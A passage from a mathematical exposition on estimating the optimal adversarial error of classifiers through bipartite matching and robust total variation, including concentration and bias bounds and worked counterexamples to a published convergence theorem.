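At ε = 0.6, the point 2 also has 1.4 and 2.6 as neighbours. If we pair 2 with 1.4, the point 1 loses its only neighbour and the matching stops at one pair. We can enlarge it using the route from 1 to 1.4 to 2 to 2.3, which starts and ends at unmatched points and alternates between pairs outside the matching and pairs in it. Dropping the pair (2, 1.4) and adding (1, 1.4) and (2, 2.3) gives two pairs. Matching algorithms search for such routes, and a matching is maximum when none remain. There can be several maximum matchings (2 could equally well go with 2.6), so which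 points stay unmatched may be arbitrary, but the number of unmatched points is the same in all of them.

### From the matching to a classifier

The matching also provides a classifier that reaches the lowest error on the sample. The König–Egerváry theorem guarantees a minimum cover, a set of M points that contains at least one point of every joined pair. To find one from the matching, we start at the unmatched points of A and move to all their neighbours in B. From each of these, we move to its partner in the matching, then to all the partner's neighbours, and so on until we reach no new points. The cover consists of the points of A that we never reached and the points of B that we did. It contains exactly one point of every matched pair. Bhagoji and colleagues prove their error formula for general distributions by alternating in the same way, with an optimal coupling in place of the matching.

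Once we remove the cover, no remaining point of A lies within ε of a remaining point of B. We can therefore use the remaining points of A as the set U in the dual form. The classifier built from U labels everything within r = ε/2 of these points "A" and everything else "B". It fails only on the M points of the cover, so its adversarial error on the sample is M/2n, which is optimal.

In the example at ε = 0.5, the unmatched points of A are 0 and 5. They have no neighbours, so the search ends immediately and the cover is {1, 2}. The classifier labels the intervals from −0.25 to 0.25 and from 4.75 to 5.25 as "A" and the rest of the line as "B". It fails only on the inputs at 1 and 2. This is optimal for these eight points, but the classifier would probably do poorly on new inputs, since it would mislabel a class A input at 0.5 or 4.

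*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses the same construction as a defence, called adversarial pruning. The method deletes a minimum cover from the training data, then trains a standard classifier, such as nearest neighbours, on the remaining points. *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) examines when classifiers trained this way approach the optimal adversarial error as the sample grows.

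### Running time

Computing all distances takes n² steps. If each point has k neighbours on average, the matching itself takes at most on the order of kn√(2n) steps, according to Harel and Mannor. Bhagoji and colleagues use 2,000 images per class, which gives four million distances. With ten neighbours per image, the matching would take about 20,000 × √4,000, or 1.3 million steps, so computing the distances would take longer than the matching. The Hungarian algorithm, which handles transport problems with arbitrary costs, takes on the order of the number of points cubed, here 4,000³ or 64 billion steps. TV_ε takes fewer steps because its transport cost is always 0 or 1.

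*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* recommends the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, notes that the graph of close pairs is usually sparse in practice, and mentions approximate methods that run in linear time. Stopping early can leave the matching too small, which makes the estimate of TV_ε too high. It can also leave the cover too large, which deletes more points than necessary. The cover still separates the classes, so the classifier built from it remains robust on the points that are left. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of points to delete is NP-hard, so an efficient exact method is unlikely to exist.

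### Fluctuation around the mean

Let T be the matching estimate and E[T] its average over all possible samples of size n. The estimation error has two parts:

T − TV_ε(P, Q) = (T − E[T]) + (E[T] − TV_ε(P, Q)).

The first bracket is the fluctuation from one sample to another, and the second is the bias.

The fluctuation is small because each point has little influence. Deleting a point removes at most one matched pair and adding a point adds at most one, so replacing one of the 2n points changes M by at most 1 and T by at most 1/n.

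McDiarmid's inequality turns this stability into a probability. Suppose that a function of independent variables changes by at most c_i when we replace the i-th variable and keep the others. Then the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/Σc_i²). Here the sum has 2n terms of 1/n², which add up to 2/n, so

Pr(T ≥ E[T] + t) ≤ exp(−n t²).

The same bound holds for T ≤ E[T] − t, so the probability that T differs from its mean by at least t in either direction is at most twice the bound. This doesn't depend on the distributions or the dimension. With 1,476 points per class, T lies within 0.05 of its mean with probability at least 95%, whether the inputs have two coordinates or 3,072. Measuring the adversarial error of one fixed classifier to the same accuracy took 738 test examples in total.

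Harel and Mannor state a similar bound without a detailed proof. For samples of sizes n ≥ m, they bound the probability of a deviation of t in either direction by exp(−t²m²/4n). For equal samples this is exp(−n t²/4), which would require 4,794 points per class in the same example. Their bound omits the factor of 2 needed to cover both directions, which makes it false for very small samples. For example, if we draw one point from each class and the two points lie within ε of each other half the time, T is 0 or 1 with equal probability. It therefore always differs from its mean by ½, but the bound gives this deviation a probability of at most exp(−1/16) ≈ 0.94.

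For unequal samples, the paper's bound gets worse as the larger sample size n grows, because m²/4n shrinks. This happens because the estimate averages the two unmatched shares. In the weighted version, replacing a point changes the estimate by at most 1/n in one sample and 1/m in the other, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the bound exp(−2t²nm/(n + m)), which improves with every additional point from either class.

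### Why the bias is upward

The bias has a definite sign because TV_ε is jointly convex in the two distributions. Suppose we have one pair of distributions P and Q, another pair P′ and Q′, and a number λ between 0 and 1. With probability λ we draw two points from an optimal coupling of P and Q, and otherwise from an optimal coupling of P′ and Q′. This procedure is a coupling of the two mixtures, so

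TV_ε(λP + (1 − λ)P′, λQ + (1 − λ)Q′) ≤ λ TV_ε(P, Q) + (1 − λ) TV_ε(P′, Q′).

Manole and Ramdas (2021), in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences*, use this property for transport with any non-negative cost.

Let P_n and Q_n be the two samples, with weight 1/n on each point. Averaged over all possible samples, P_n is P and Q_n is Q. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function. Therefore

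TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ E[TV_ε(P_n, Q_n)] = E[T].

The upward bias also comes from classifiers fitting samples by accident. The optimal classifier for P and Q has, on average over samples, the same error on the sample as on the distributions, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. The classifier with two short intervals in the eight-point example is an extreme case of this accidental fit.

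The bias exists even in simple cases. Suppose both classes put probability ½ on each of the same two points, which are more than ε apart. The classes are identical, so TV_ε = 0. The estimate is the difference between the numbers of first-class and second-class inputs at one of the points, divided by n. Its mean is the probability that 2n tosses of a fair coin give equally many heads and tails, which is 0.5 for n = 1, 0.375 for n = 2, 0.176 for n = 10 and 0.056 for n = 100.

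Single estimates can still be too low. Suppose all inputs of the first class and 99% of the second lie at one point, and the other 1% of the second class lies far away. TV_ε is then 0.01. With 50 inputs per class, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains no distant input and the estimate is 0. The estimate is still unbiased in this case, because its mean is exactly 0.01.

### Why the bias falls as the sample grows

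Manole and Ramdas also prove that the expected estimate never increases with the sample size. If we number n + 1 points from each class and leave out the i-th point of both samples, for each i in turn, we get n + 1 pairs of smaller samples whose average is the full pair. By joint convexity, the estimate from the full samples is at most the average of the estimates from the smaller ones. Each smaller pair is a pair of random samples of size n, so the mean estimate at size n + 1 is at most the mean at size n.

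In the example at ε = 0.5, we can number the points in each class from left to right and leave out the two points with the same number, one number at a time. Leaving out 0 and 1.4 breaks one matched pair, and the estimate from the remaining three points per class is 2/3. Leaving out 1 and 2.3 breaks both pairs and gives 1. Leaving out 2 and 2.6 gives 2/3, and leaving out 5 and 9 gives 1/3. The average is 2/3, which is higher than the estimate of 0.5 from the full samples.

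Manole and Ramdas let either sample grow on its own and prove the stronger result that the sequence of estimates is a reverse submartingale. The survey *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls this "a curious property" of convex quantities. For n = 1, the mean estimate is the probability that two independent draws lie more than ε apart, and it cannot increase as n grows. The argument does not determine how fast the mean decreases or whether it reaches TV_ε.

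The bound on the fluctuation is the same in every dimension, so any dependence on dimension must come from the bias. Harel and Mannor also conclude this, but they write the bias as an absolute difference and do not give its sign. Convexity implies that the bias can only push the mean estimate up. High-dimensional classes therefore tend to look more separable in a sample than they are, and the optimal adversarial error looks too low. Manole and Ramdas's confidence intervals for transport costs have the same asymmetry. They allow for bias only on the side that covers estimates above the true value, and this allowance usually makes up most of the interval's length.

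Adding a penalty to the transport problem can make the bias depend less heavily on dimension. *On the sample complexity of entropic optimal transport* (2022) studies a penalty that favours spread-out couplings. The bias is still upward, but it is at most of order 1/n. *General Divergence Regularized Optimal Transport* (2025) proves dimension-free bounds for other penalties, with the same split into bias and fluctuation. However, the penalty changes the quantity being estimated, so the penalised cost no longer gives the optimal adversarial error.

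*Adversarial Risk via Optimal Transport and Optimal Couplings* warns that an optimal error of 0 on a dataset may not hold for the underlying distributions, and tries another remedy. Pydi and Jog replace each data point with a narrow Gaussian centered on it, match the original points, and then couple the Gaussians of matched points. This gives a lower bound on the optimal error for the resulting Gaussian mixtures. Whether the bound is informative about the true distributions depends on how well the mixtures approximate them.

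### The bootstrap correction

Harel and Mannor propose correcting the bias with the bootstrap, which draws n points with replacement from each sample, recomputes the matching estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the results is used in place of the unknown spread of T. Harel and Mannor use the bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) version, which shifts the ends of the confidence interval according to how many resampled estimates fall below the original one, and also adjusts for skewness.

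Resampling treats the two samples as if they were the true distributions, so the convexity argument applies again and the resampled estimates are on average at least as high as the original. The average difference is the bootstrap's estimate of the bias. Subtracting it moves the estimate in the right direction, but may not move it far enough.

Harel and Mannor tried the method in simulations with uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [Δ, 1 + Δ]. They used five thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5, ten shifts Δ between 0 and 2ε for each threshold, and up to 5,000 points per class. They tested the hypothesis TV_ε = 0, which is true here when Δ ≤ ε. For larger shifts, TV_ε equals Δ − ε. Averaged over 500 repetitions, the BCa intervals led to false rejections and missed differences less than 5% of the time at every sample size. Tests based on the theoretical error bounds missed many more differences in small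 samples, especially for small ε. They conclude that the estimate converges clearly faster than their bounds suggest. They do not report results for each shift separately, although a shift just above ε must be much harder to detect than a shift of 2ε.

These simulations are all one-dimensional, so they do not test the correction in the setting that motivated it. Bootstrap theory also gives little support for the correction, because the accuracy that Harel and Mannor cite for BCa intervals holds for statistics that vary smoothly with the data. *Beyond entropic regularization* (2025) shows that the optimal plan computed from observed frequencies is not a smooth function of them, even in the simplest discrete transport problems, and that it remains biased in large samples. That result is about the plan, but the plan's cost is not smooth either. By the dual formula, the cost is a maximum over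 sets U, and it has a kink wherever two different sets tie for the maximum.

The bootstrap fails completely when no point of one sample lies within ε of any point of the other. The matching estimate is then 1. Resampling only repeats existing points, so it cannot create a close pair, and every resampled estimate is also 1. The estimated bias and spread are therefore both 0, even if P and Q are the same distribution.

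## How many samples are enough

The fluctuation of the matching estimate is small in every dimension, so the sample size needed depends on how fast its mean falls towards TV_ε. Harel and Mannor address this in their main convergence theorem by counting boxes of side ε. The theorem is false as stated. A version with a tolerance in the threshold is true but requires far more samples.

### The box-counting theorem

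Suppose we draw n independent points from each of two distributions P and Q on the unit cube [0, 1]^d, and measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate (the maximum norm). Let K be the number of disjoint boxes of side ε needed to cover the region where P and Q have their mass. Theorem 3 of Harel and Mannor states that, for every δ between 0 and 1, the matching estimate T satisfies

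|T − TV_ε(P, Q)| ≤ √(2[ln(2(2^K − 2)) + ln(1/δ)] / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. If the samples differ in size, n is the smaller size. The theorem assumes nothing else about P and Q, and Harel and Mannor add that it carries over to other distances with slightly different constants.

The term 2^K comes from comparing a sample with its distribution box by box. The total variation between the two sets of box frequencies is the largest error in the frequency of any union of boxes. There are 2^K unions, and the empty and full ones have no error. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error for each of the others, and adding up the failure probabilities for both samples gives 2(2^K − 2)exp(−nη²/2) for an error of η. Setting this equal to δ gives the formula.

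When K is large, solving the formula for n gives about 1.4 K/η² points per class. For the whole cube, K is (1/ε)^d, so at ε = 0.5 each added dimension doubles the requirement. At this ε, the theorem requires 1,266 points per class at d = 2 for an error of 0.1 with 95% confidence, about 1.4 × 10^5 at d = 10, and 1.5 × 10^8 at d = 20. Reducing ε to 0.1 raises the requirement at d = 10 to 1.4 × 10^12.

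When 1/ε is not a whole number, (1/ε)^d can be far smaller than the number of boxes needed to cover the cube. At ε = 0.9 and d = 10, (1/ε)^d is about 2.9, but the cube has 1,024 corners. Any two corners are at distance 1, so no box can contain both, and a cover needs at least 1,024 boxes. Harel and Mannor use (1/ε)^d without rounding 1/ε up in the test procedures they derive from the theorem.

### Two segments that hardly ever match

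An example with straight-line distance contradicts the theorem. Let P be uniform on the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 0), and let Q be uniform on the segment from (0, ε) to (1, ε). If we pair each point of P with the point of Q directly above it, every pair is exactly ε apart, so TV_ε(P, Q) = 0. All other pairs are more than ε apart. If we draw a random sample from each distribution, the probability that any point of one lies directly above a point of the other is zero, so the matching estimate is 1 at every sample size. For an attack budget of ε/2, the optimal adversarial error is ½, while the error computed from the samples is 0.

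The maximum norm requires a different arrangement, because a point can then be within ε of many points on a parallel segment. Let P be uniform on the points (t, ½ − t) with t between 0 and ½, and let Q be P shifted by ½ in both coordinates. The point of P with parameter t and the point of Q with parameter s differ by ½ + (s − t) in the first coordinate and ½ − (s − t) in the second. The larger absolute difference is ½ + |s − t|, which is their distance. At ε = ½, as before, TV_ε = 0 but the estimate is almost surely 1 for every n.

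These examples rely on exact ties, but a slightly larger threshold hardly helps. Suppose ε = ½ + 10^−6 and n = 1,000. Two random points are now within ε if their parameters differ by at most 10^−6, which happens with probability about 4 × 10^−6. On average, about four of the million possible pairs are close enough, so the mean estimate is at least 0.996. TV_ε is still 0, and four boxes cover the square, so the theorem bounds the error by 0.11 with 95% confidence. But by Markov's inequality, the estimate exceeds 0.11 in more than 99% of samples.

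Changing the constants cannot fix this, because with ε = ½ + 1/n² the expected number of close pairs is about four at every n. Requiring P and Q to have densities doesn't help either. We can spread each point of the segments evenly over a square of side 10^−7, and TV_ε stays at 0 while the expected number of close pairs stays at about four. The same construction works for any threshold below 1 if we shorten the segments and shift Q by ε instead of ½, and it fits into any cube of dimension d ≥ 2.

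Harel and Mannor base a significance test on the theorem. The test rejects the hypothesis TV_ε ≤ θ when the estimate exceeds θ by more than the theorem's error bound. It is supposed to reject a true hypothesis with probability at most δ, but for the two segments at ε = ½, with θ = 0 and δ = 0.05, it always rejects the true hypothesis once each sample has 13 points.

Their reverse test, which accepts similarity when the estimate is far enough below θ, remains valid. It fails only if the estimate is too low, and the upward bias makes this unlikely. Since E[T] ≥ TV_ε, McDiarmid's inequality gives

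Pr(T ≤ TV_ε(P, Q) − t) ≤ exp(−n t²).

With 95% confidence, 300 points per class are enough to keep the estimate from falling more than 0.1 below TV_ε in any dimension. The theorem's bound on underestimation is correct but extremely loose. At d = 10, ε = 0.5 and n = 5,000, it gives an error bound of 0.53, when 0.025 would be enough.

In one dimension, the estimate converges to TV_ε. Let U be any closed subset of [0, 1]. The enlarged set U^ε consists of separate intervals of length at least 2ε, so there are at most 1 + 1/(2ε) of them. In the dual formula, we can replace U by the set of all points whose ε-neighbourhood lies in U^ε. This set contains U, has the same enlargement, and is also a union of at most that many intervals. We can therefore calculate TV_ε using only sets made of a bounded number of intervals. Sample frequencies of intervals have errors of order 1/√n, uniformly over all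 intervals, so the error of the estimate has the same order. This agrees with Harel and Mannor's one-dimensional simulations. In two dimensions, the boundary of U^ε can have arbitrarily many small notches, and such a set can separate the samples on one diagonal segment from those on the other.

### The gap in the proof

Harel and Mannor begin their proof by dividing each box of side ε into cells of side ε/k and rounding every point to the centre of its cell. They correctly conclude that the rounding changes the threshold by at most ε/k, because each point in a pair moves by at most ε/2k.

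Lemma 15 of the proof then compares the rounded samples with the rounded distributions. It claims that their robust total variations at threshold ε differ by at most

½ Σ |P_n(B) − P(B)| + ½ Σ |Q_n(B) − Q(B)|,

where the sums run over the K large boxes B. The idea is that any two points in the same box are within ε of each other, so only errors in the box totals should matter. If a sample has too many points at one end of a box and too few at the other, moving mass within the box should repair the error for free.

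But moving mass within a box counts toward the permitted distance, and the optimal coupling can already move mass the full permitted distance from one box to another. Let ε = 0.5, and let P have half its mass at each of (0.05, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.05). Let Q have half its mass at each of (0.55, 0.95) and (0.95, 0.55). Each point of P is exactly 0.5 from one point of Q and 0.9 from the other, so TV_ε = 0. Suppose that a sample of 100 from P has 60 points at its first location and 40 at its second, while a sample of 100 from Q splits evenly. We can match only 50 + 40 = 90 pairs, so the estimate is 0.1. All of P lies in the lower left box and all of Q in the upper right box, so the box totals are exactly right, and Lemma 15 would imply an error of 0.

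Harel and Mannor try to correct the optimal coupling by changing the amounts it sends between cells of the same box, without making any amount negative. In the example, the coupling sends nothing within either box, so all changes must be zero or positive. But the second location of P has 40 points instead of the expected 50, so its changes would have to add up to −0.1. Harel and Mannor argue by duality that a suitable correction always exists. In that argument, they bound a weighted sum by replacing every weight with the smallest one, which is valid only if no term is negative. These terms add up to zero, so some are negative unless all are zero.

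The last step of the proof lets k grow, so that the thresholds ε(1 − 1/k) and ε(1 + 1/k) both approach ε, and assumes that the values of TV at the two thresholds also approach each other. This is false for the diagonal segments at ε = ½, because TV is 1 at every threshold below ½ and 0 from ½ upwards. This error alone would be minor, because TV_ε never rises as ε grows and so can jump at no more than countably many thresholds, which could be excluded. But because of Lemma 15, the theorem also fails at ε = ½ + 10^−6, where TV does not jump.

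Harel and Mannor published a journal version in 2015. In its abstract they again report bounds on the convergence of the estimate and an analysis of robustness to outliers, but they don't mention a correction or a tolerance. The diagonal segments are a counterexample to any bound of this form that is claimed to hold for all P and Q, regardless of the proof offered.

The discontinuity also affects problems with more than two classes. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely classes at the points (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and measure distance as the sum of the coordinate differences. With a budget of 1, the attacker can move all three to the origin, and the best classifier errs with probability 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly farther to the left, the attacker can no longer confuse it with the others, and the error drops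 to 1/3. Kim and Kwon prove that the optimal error under such attacks is upper semicontinuous. This means that as samples converge to the true distribution, their optimal error can stay below the true value but not above it. The matching estimate is biased in the same direction.

Kim and Kwon avoid the jump by replacing the hard budget with a cost that grows smoothly with the distance moved, such as (distance/budget)^p with p > 1. The expected excess risk of the best classifier for the sample then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/d) for d ≥ 3, up to a constant. They also find the limiting distribution of the optimal risk on the sample, but it is centred on the mean of that risk rather than the true value, so the bias remains. To centre it on the true value, they first add noise to the data. Both changes alter the problem, so the optimal risk is no longer ½(1 − TV_{2r}).

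### A bound with a tolerance

To obtain a correct bound for the original quantity, we can compare the estimate with TV at slightly different thresholds. Let K(h) be the covering number of the space for cells of diameter h, which we can take to be disjoint. Within each cell, we pair as much of the mass of P with the mass of the sample P_n as possible. These pairs are at most h apart, so

TV_h(P, P_n) ≤ ½ Σ |P_n(B) − P(B)|,

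where the sum now runs over the K(h) small cells. A cell of probability p has a sample frequency with standard deviation at most √(p/n), so the mean of the right side is at most ½ Σ √(p/n). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality this is at most ½√(K(h)/n). The same holds for Q.

The two-radius triangle inequality, applied twice in each direction, now gives

TV_{ε+2h}(P, Q) − Δ ≤ T ≤ TV_{ε−2h}(P, Q) + Δ,

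where ε ≥ 2h and Δ = TV_h(P, P_n) + TV_h(Q, Q_n). The mean of Δ is at most √(K(h)/n). With n ≥ K(h)/η² points per class, the estimate therefore lies between TV at the thresholds ε + 2h and ε − 2h, up to an error whose mean is at most η. The tolerance is 2h, or twice the diameter of a cell. By McDiarmid's inequality, T exceeds the upper limit TV_{ε−2h} + √(K(h)/n) by more than √(3/n) in at most 5% of samples.

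In this argument, unlike in Lemma 15, every move of mass within a cell reduces the threshold by the cell's diameter. The cells must therefore be small compared with the tolerance as well as with ε.

The following table lists sufficient sample sizes for h = 0.1 and η = 0.1, which give a tolerance of 0.2. The last column is for straight-line distance and uses a grid of cubes with a diagonal of at most 0.1.

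| Dimension d | Cells, maximum norm | Points per class, maximum norm | Points per class, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 | 10^4 | 2.3 × 10^4 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 10^5 | 5.8 × 10^5 |
| 5 | 10^5 | 10^7 | 6.4 × 10^8 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^17 |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^22 | 1.2 × 10^35 |
| 3,072 | 10^3072 | 10^3074 | about 10^8432 |

None of these numbers depends on ε. At d = 10, the maximum norm requires 10^12 points per class, seven million times as many as Harel and Mannor's theorem requires at ε = 0.5. These sample sizes are enough for every pair of distributions on the cube, but a particular pair may need far fewer.

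A slightly different argument halves both the tolerance and the sample size. We draw n pairs (X, Y′) from an optimal coupling of P and Q at threshold ε − h, and n further points Y from Q independently. Let P_n, Q′_n and Q_n be the samples of the X, Y′ and Y. Then

TV_ε(P_n, Q_n) ≤ TV_{ε−h}(P_n, Q′_n) + TV_h(Q′_n, Q_n).

The first term on the right is at most the share of pairs more than ε − h apart, which has mean TV_{ε−h}(P, Q). The second compares two independent samples from Q, and counting cells as before bounds its mean by √(K(h)/2n). Since the mean estimate is never below TV_ε, we get

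TV_ε(P, Q) ≤ E[T] ≤ TV_{ε−h}(P, Q) + √(K(h)/2n).

For an expected error of 0.1, this requires 50 points per class for each cell. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, enough for 100 cells. With h = 0.1 and the maximum norm, 100 cells cover the two-dimensional square but no higher-dimensional cube.

If we set h = ε, the upper limit becomes the ordinary total variation plus √(K(ε)/2n). Counting boxes at scale ε, as in Harel and Mannor's theorem, therefore proves that the mean estimate lies between TV_ε and roughly TV. For the diagonal segments TV is 1, so the upper limit allows an estimate of 1. If P = Q, both TV_ε and TV are 0, and boxes of side ε are small enough. At ε = 0.5, the mean estimate is then at most 0.1 with 51,200 points per class at d = 10 and 52 million at d = 20. Harel and Mannor's formula is correct when P = Q, because the estimate is at most the total variation between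 the box frequencies of the two samples. More generally, the formula holds whenever P and Q give every box the same probability.

The refined bound also gives a sufficient sample size for the diagonal segments at ε = ½ + 10^−6. TV is 0 at every threshold from ½ upwards, so we can choose h = 10^−6. Only the segment that carries Q needs covering, which takes 500,000 cells. The mean estimate is at most 0.1 once each class has 25 million points. The cells must be this small because TV jumps just below ε. Without a tolerance, no finite sample size works for all P and Q, because the jump can be arbitrarily close to ε or exactly at it.

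For a fixed pair of distributions on the cube, the estimate converges to TV_ε at every threshold ε where TV_ε does not jump. As n grows, the term √(K(h)/2n) goes to zero for each fixed h, and we can then let h shrink to zero. How fast the estimate converges depends on how steeply TV_ε falls just below the threshold. For the Gaussian classes N(0, 1) and N(1, 1), TV_ε falls by at most 0.4 per unit of ε, so a tolerance of 0.1 changes TV_ε by at most 0.04.

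If TV_ε falls by at most L per unit of ε between ε − h and ε, the bias is at most Lh + √(K(h)/2n). Larger cells increase the first term and reduce the second. For K(h) = h^(−d), the best choice of h gives a bias of order n^(−1/(d+2)). With L = 1 and d = 10, a bias of at most 0.1 requires 12 cells along each axis and about 1.1 × 10^14 points per class. L depends on the unknown distributions, so someone who has only the samples would have to assume a value for it.

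### Convergence in the ∞-Wasserstein distance

The cell bound allows a small part of the mass to go unpaired, while W_∞(P, P_n) requires all of it to be paired. If W_∞(P, P_n) and W_∞(Q, Q_n) are both at most w, then TV_w(P, P_n) and TV_w(Q, Q_n) are 0, and the two-radius triangle inequality gives

TV_{ε+2w}(P, Q) ≤ T ≤ TV_{ε−2w}(P, Q),

so the whole error is in the threshold.

García Trillos and Slepčev (2014), in *On the rate of convergence of empirical measures in ∞-transportation distance*, prove that W_∞(P, P_n) is at most a constant times

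- (ln n)^(3/4) / n^(1/2) for d = 2,
- (ln n / n)^(1/d) for d ≥ 3,

with a probability that approaches 1 as n grows. They require P to have a density that lies between two positive constants on a bounded, connected region with a Lipschitz boundary (one that may have corners but no cusps). The constant depends on the region and on the bounds for the density. Leighton and Shor had already found this rate for uniform points on the square, and Shor and Yukich for uniform points on higher-dimensional cubes.

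We can see why no faster rate is possible for d ≥ 3 by dividing the cube into boxes of volume (ln n)/(2n) and drawing n uniform points. Each box stays empty with probability about n^(−1/2), and there are 2n / ln n boxes, so many will be empty. The mass at the centre of an empty box has to move at least half the box's side length, which is of order (ln n / n)^(1/d).

García Trillos and Slepčev obtain the upper bound by repeatedly cutting boxes in half and correcting the imbalance between the halves. A box of side s contains about ns^d points, so random variation makes its halves unequal by a relative amount of order (ns^d)^(−1/2). To correct this, mass must move a distance of order s(ns^d)^(−1/2) = n^(−1/2) s^(1−d/2). For d ≥ 3 this distance grows as the boxes get smaller, so the smallest boxes contribute most and the rate depends on the dimension. For d = 1 the largest boxes contribute most,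 and for d = 2 all sizes contribute equally, which makes that case the hardest to analyse.

If we set the unknown constant to 1, a value of w = 0.1 requires about 9,100 points per class at d = 3, 2.6 × 10^11 at d = 10 and 5 × 10^21 at d = 20. For the same tolerance of 0.2, the cell bound gives 10^5, 10^12 and 10^22. The required sample size therefore grows with dimension at nearly the same rate under both methods, although the cell bound makes no assumptions about the density.

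The rate for W_∞ depends on the assumptions about the density. *On the rate of convergence of empirical measure in ∞-Wasserstein distance* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2018) gives the example of a distribution that is uniform on the intervals (0, 1/3) and (2/3, 1). Unless exactly half the sample falls in each interval, some mass must cross the gap, so W_∞ is at least 1/3. At n = 1,000, 97% of samples split unevenly, and an exact split is even less likely in larger samples. On average, only about 1.3% of the mass has to cross, which the cell bound counts as an error of 0.013. Photographs that form separate clusters would cause the same problem, so the rate for W_∞ may not apply to them even when the matching estimate works well.

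Convergence also slows when the density is merely low in places. Liu and colleagues prove that in one dimension, if the density on (0, 1) is at least λ everywhere, W_∞ exceeds t/λ with probability at most 2exp(−2nt²). For λ = 1, 185 points are enough to keep W_∞ below 0.1 with 95% confidence. If a bounded density falls to zero at a few points, roughly in proportion to the k-th power of the distance from them, their bound on W_∞ weakens to order (ln n / n)^(1/(2k+2)). For k = 1 the exponent is ¼, compared with ½ when the density has no zeros.

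*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) bounds the distance between the decision boundary of the best classifier under attack and that of the best ordinary classifier. Under conditions on the densities, this distance is at most of order r when the ordinary boundary is smooth and of order √r when it is rougher, where r is the attack budget. Getting the same accuracy from samples in the smooth case would probably require points in every ball of radius r, or about ln(1/r)/r^d points in total, which is the same rate as before.

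Morris and colleagues' proof requires more samples. They assume that both classes have densities bounded away from zero on the same connected region, and they use García Trillos and Slepčev's rate to compare the samples with the distributions. The proof needs that rate to be below a constant multiple of r^(3/2) for rough boundaries, and of r raised to a power slightly above 2 for smooth ones. Ignoring constants and logarithms, for r = 0.1 and d = 10 this means 10^15 points for a rough boundary and slightly more than 10^20 for a smooth one, whereas the argument about balls suggests 10^10. They attribute the difference to a technical step in their proof that has to control how errors in the sample interact with an irregular boundary.

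## Why the matching estimate fails on a high-dimensional sphere

The sample sizes in the tolerance bound are sufficient, but they might be far larger than necessary. For the matching estimate, Harel and Mannor show in their Theorem 4 that exponential growth is unavoidable, using two identical classes. Let P and Q both be the uniform distribution on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the set of all points at straight-line distance 1 from the origin. Then TV_ε = 0 at every threshold. The theorem states that for ε and δ between 0 and 1 and for 0 ≤ η < 2/3, the estimate T exceeds η with probability at least 1 − δ whenever

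ln(1/δ) / (2(1 − 3η/2)²) ≤ n ≤ (η/2) e^{d(1 − ε²/2)/2}.

For η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the lower limit is 37 points per class. The upper limit contains an error, but the corrected limit is still exponential in d. A tolerance in the threshold does not help here, because the true value on the sphere is 0 whichever threshold we compare the estimate with. The diagonal segments in the previous section, by contrast, relied on a jump of TV_ε near ε.

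### Points without a partner

A point of the first sample is isolated if no point of the second sample lies within ε of it. No matching can include an isolated point, so T is at least the fraction of first-sample points that are isolated.

The points of the sphere within ε of a point x form a spherical cap around x. Let c be the fraction of the sphere that this cap covers, which by symmetry is the same for every x. Each of the n points in the second sample falls outside the cap with probability 1 − c, so x is lonely with probability (1 − c)^n, which is at least 1 − nc. The mean of T is therefore at least 1 − nc, and the estimate stays close to 1 as long as n is much smaller than 1/c.

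To get from the mean to a statement about almost every sample, Harel and Mannor treat the number of lonely points as binomial, as if each point were lonely independently of the others. This isn't quite right, because all points of the first sample face the same second sample. The repair is to fix the second sample first. Wherever its points lie, the n caps around them cover at most nc of the sphere. Given the second sample, each point of the first is then lonely independently, with some probability p ≥ 1 − nc. Chernoff's inequality bounds the probability that the share of lonely points is η or less by

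exp(−2n(p − η)²).

If nc ≤ η/2, then p − η is at least 1 − 3η/2, which is positive for η < 2/3. Requiring the bound to be at most δ gives the lower limit on n in the theorem, and the condition nc ≤ η/2 gives the upper limit once we have a bound on c.

Samples smaller than the lower limit do no better. By Markov's inequality, Pr(T ≤ η) is at most nc/(1 − η) for every n and every η below 1. For η = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this bound covers all sample sizes up to n = 0.005/c, including those below 37. Chernoff's inequality extends the range to n = 0.25/c.

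### The measure of a cap

For two points x and z on the unit sphere,

‖z − x‖² = 2 − 2⟨z, x⟩,

where ⟨z, x⟩ is the inner product. So z lies within ε of x exactly when ⟨z, x⟩ ≥ 1 − ε²/2. Harel and Mannor's Lemma 19 has the square root of the right-hand side instead. *Classification Fields* (2026) derives the correct condition in a proof about small caps, and *Asymptotic Bounds on the Combinatorial Diameter of Random Polytopes* (2021) uses it too. The square root of a number between 0 and 1 is larger than the number, so the lemma describes a cap that is too small. At ε = 0.9, it requires an inner product of at least 0.771 instead of 0.595, and only points within 0.68 of x satisfy that.

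The next step of the proof uses a standard bound from *An Elementary Introduction to Modern Convex Geometry* (Ball, 1997). For 0 ≤ t < 1, the cap of points with ⟨z, x⟩ ≥ t makes up at most e^{−dt²/2} of the sphere. The paper gives a short proof for t up to 1/√2. The cap's share of the sphere equals the share of the solid ball taken up by the cone that joins the cap to the origin. This cone fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − t²), so its share is at most (1 − t²)^{d/2}, which is at most e^{−dt²/2} because 1 − t² ≤ e^{−t²}.

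With the correct value t = 1 − ε²/2, the bound on c is e^{−d(1 − ε²/2)²/2}, and the upper limit in Theorem 4 becomes

n ≤ (η/2) e^{d(1 − ε²/2)²/2}.

At ε = 0.5, the correction lowers the exponent from 0.44d to 0.38d. At ε = 0.9 it lowers it from 0.30d to 0.18d.

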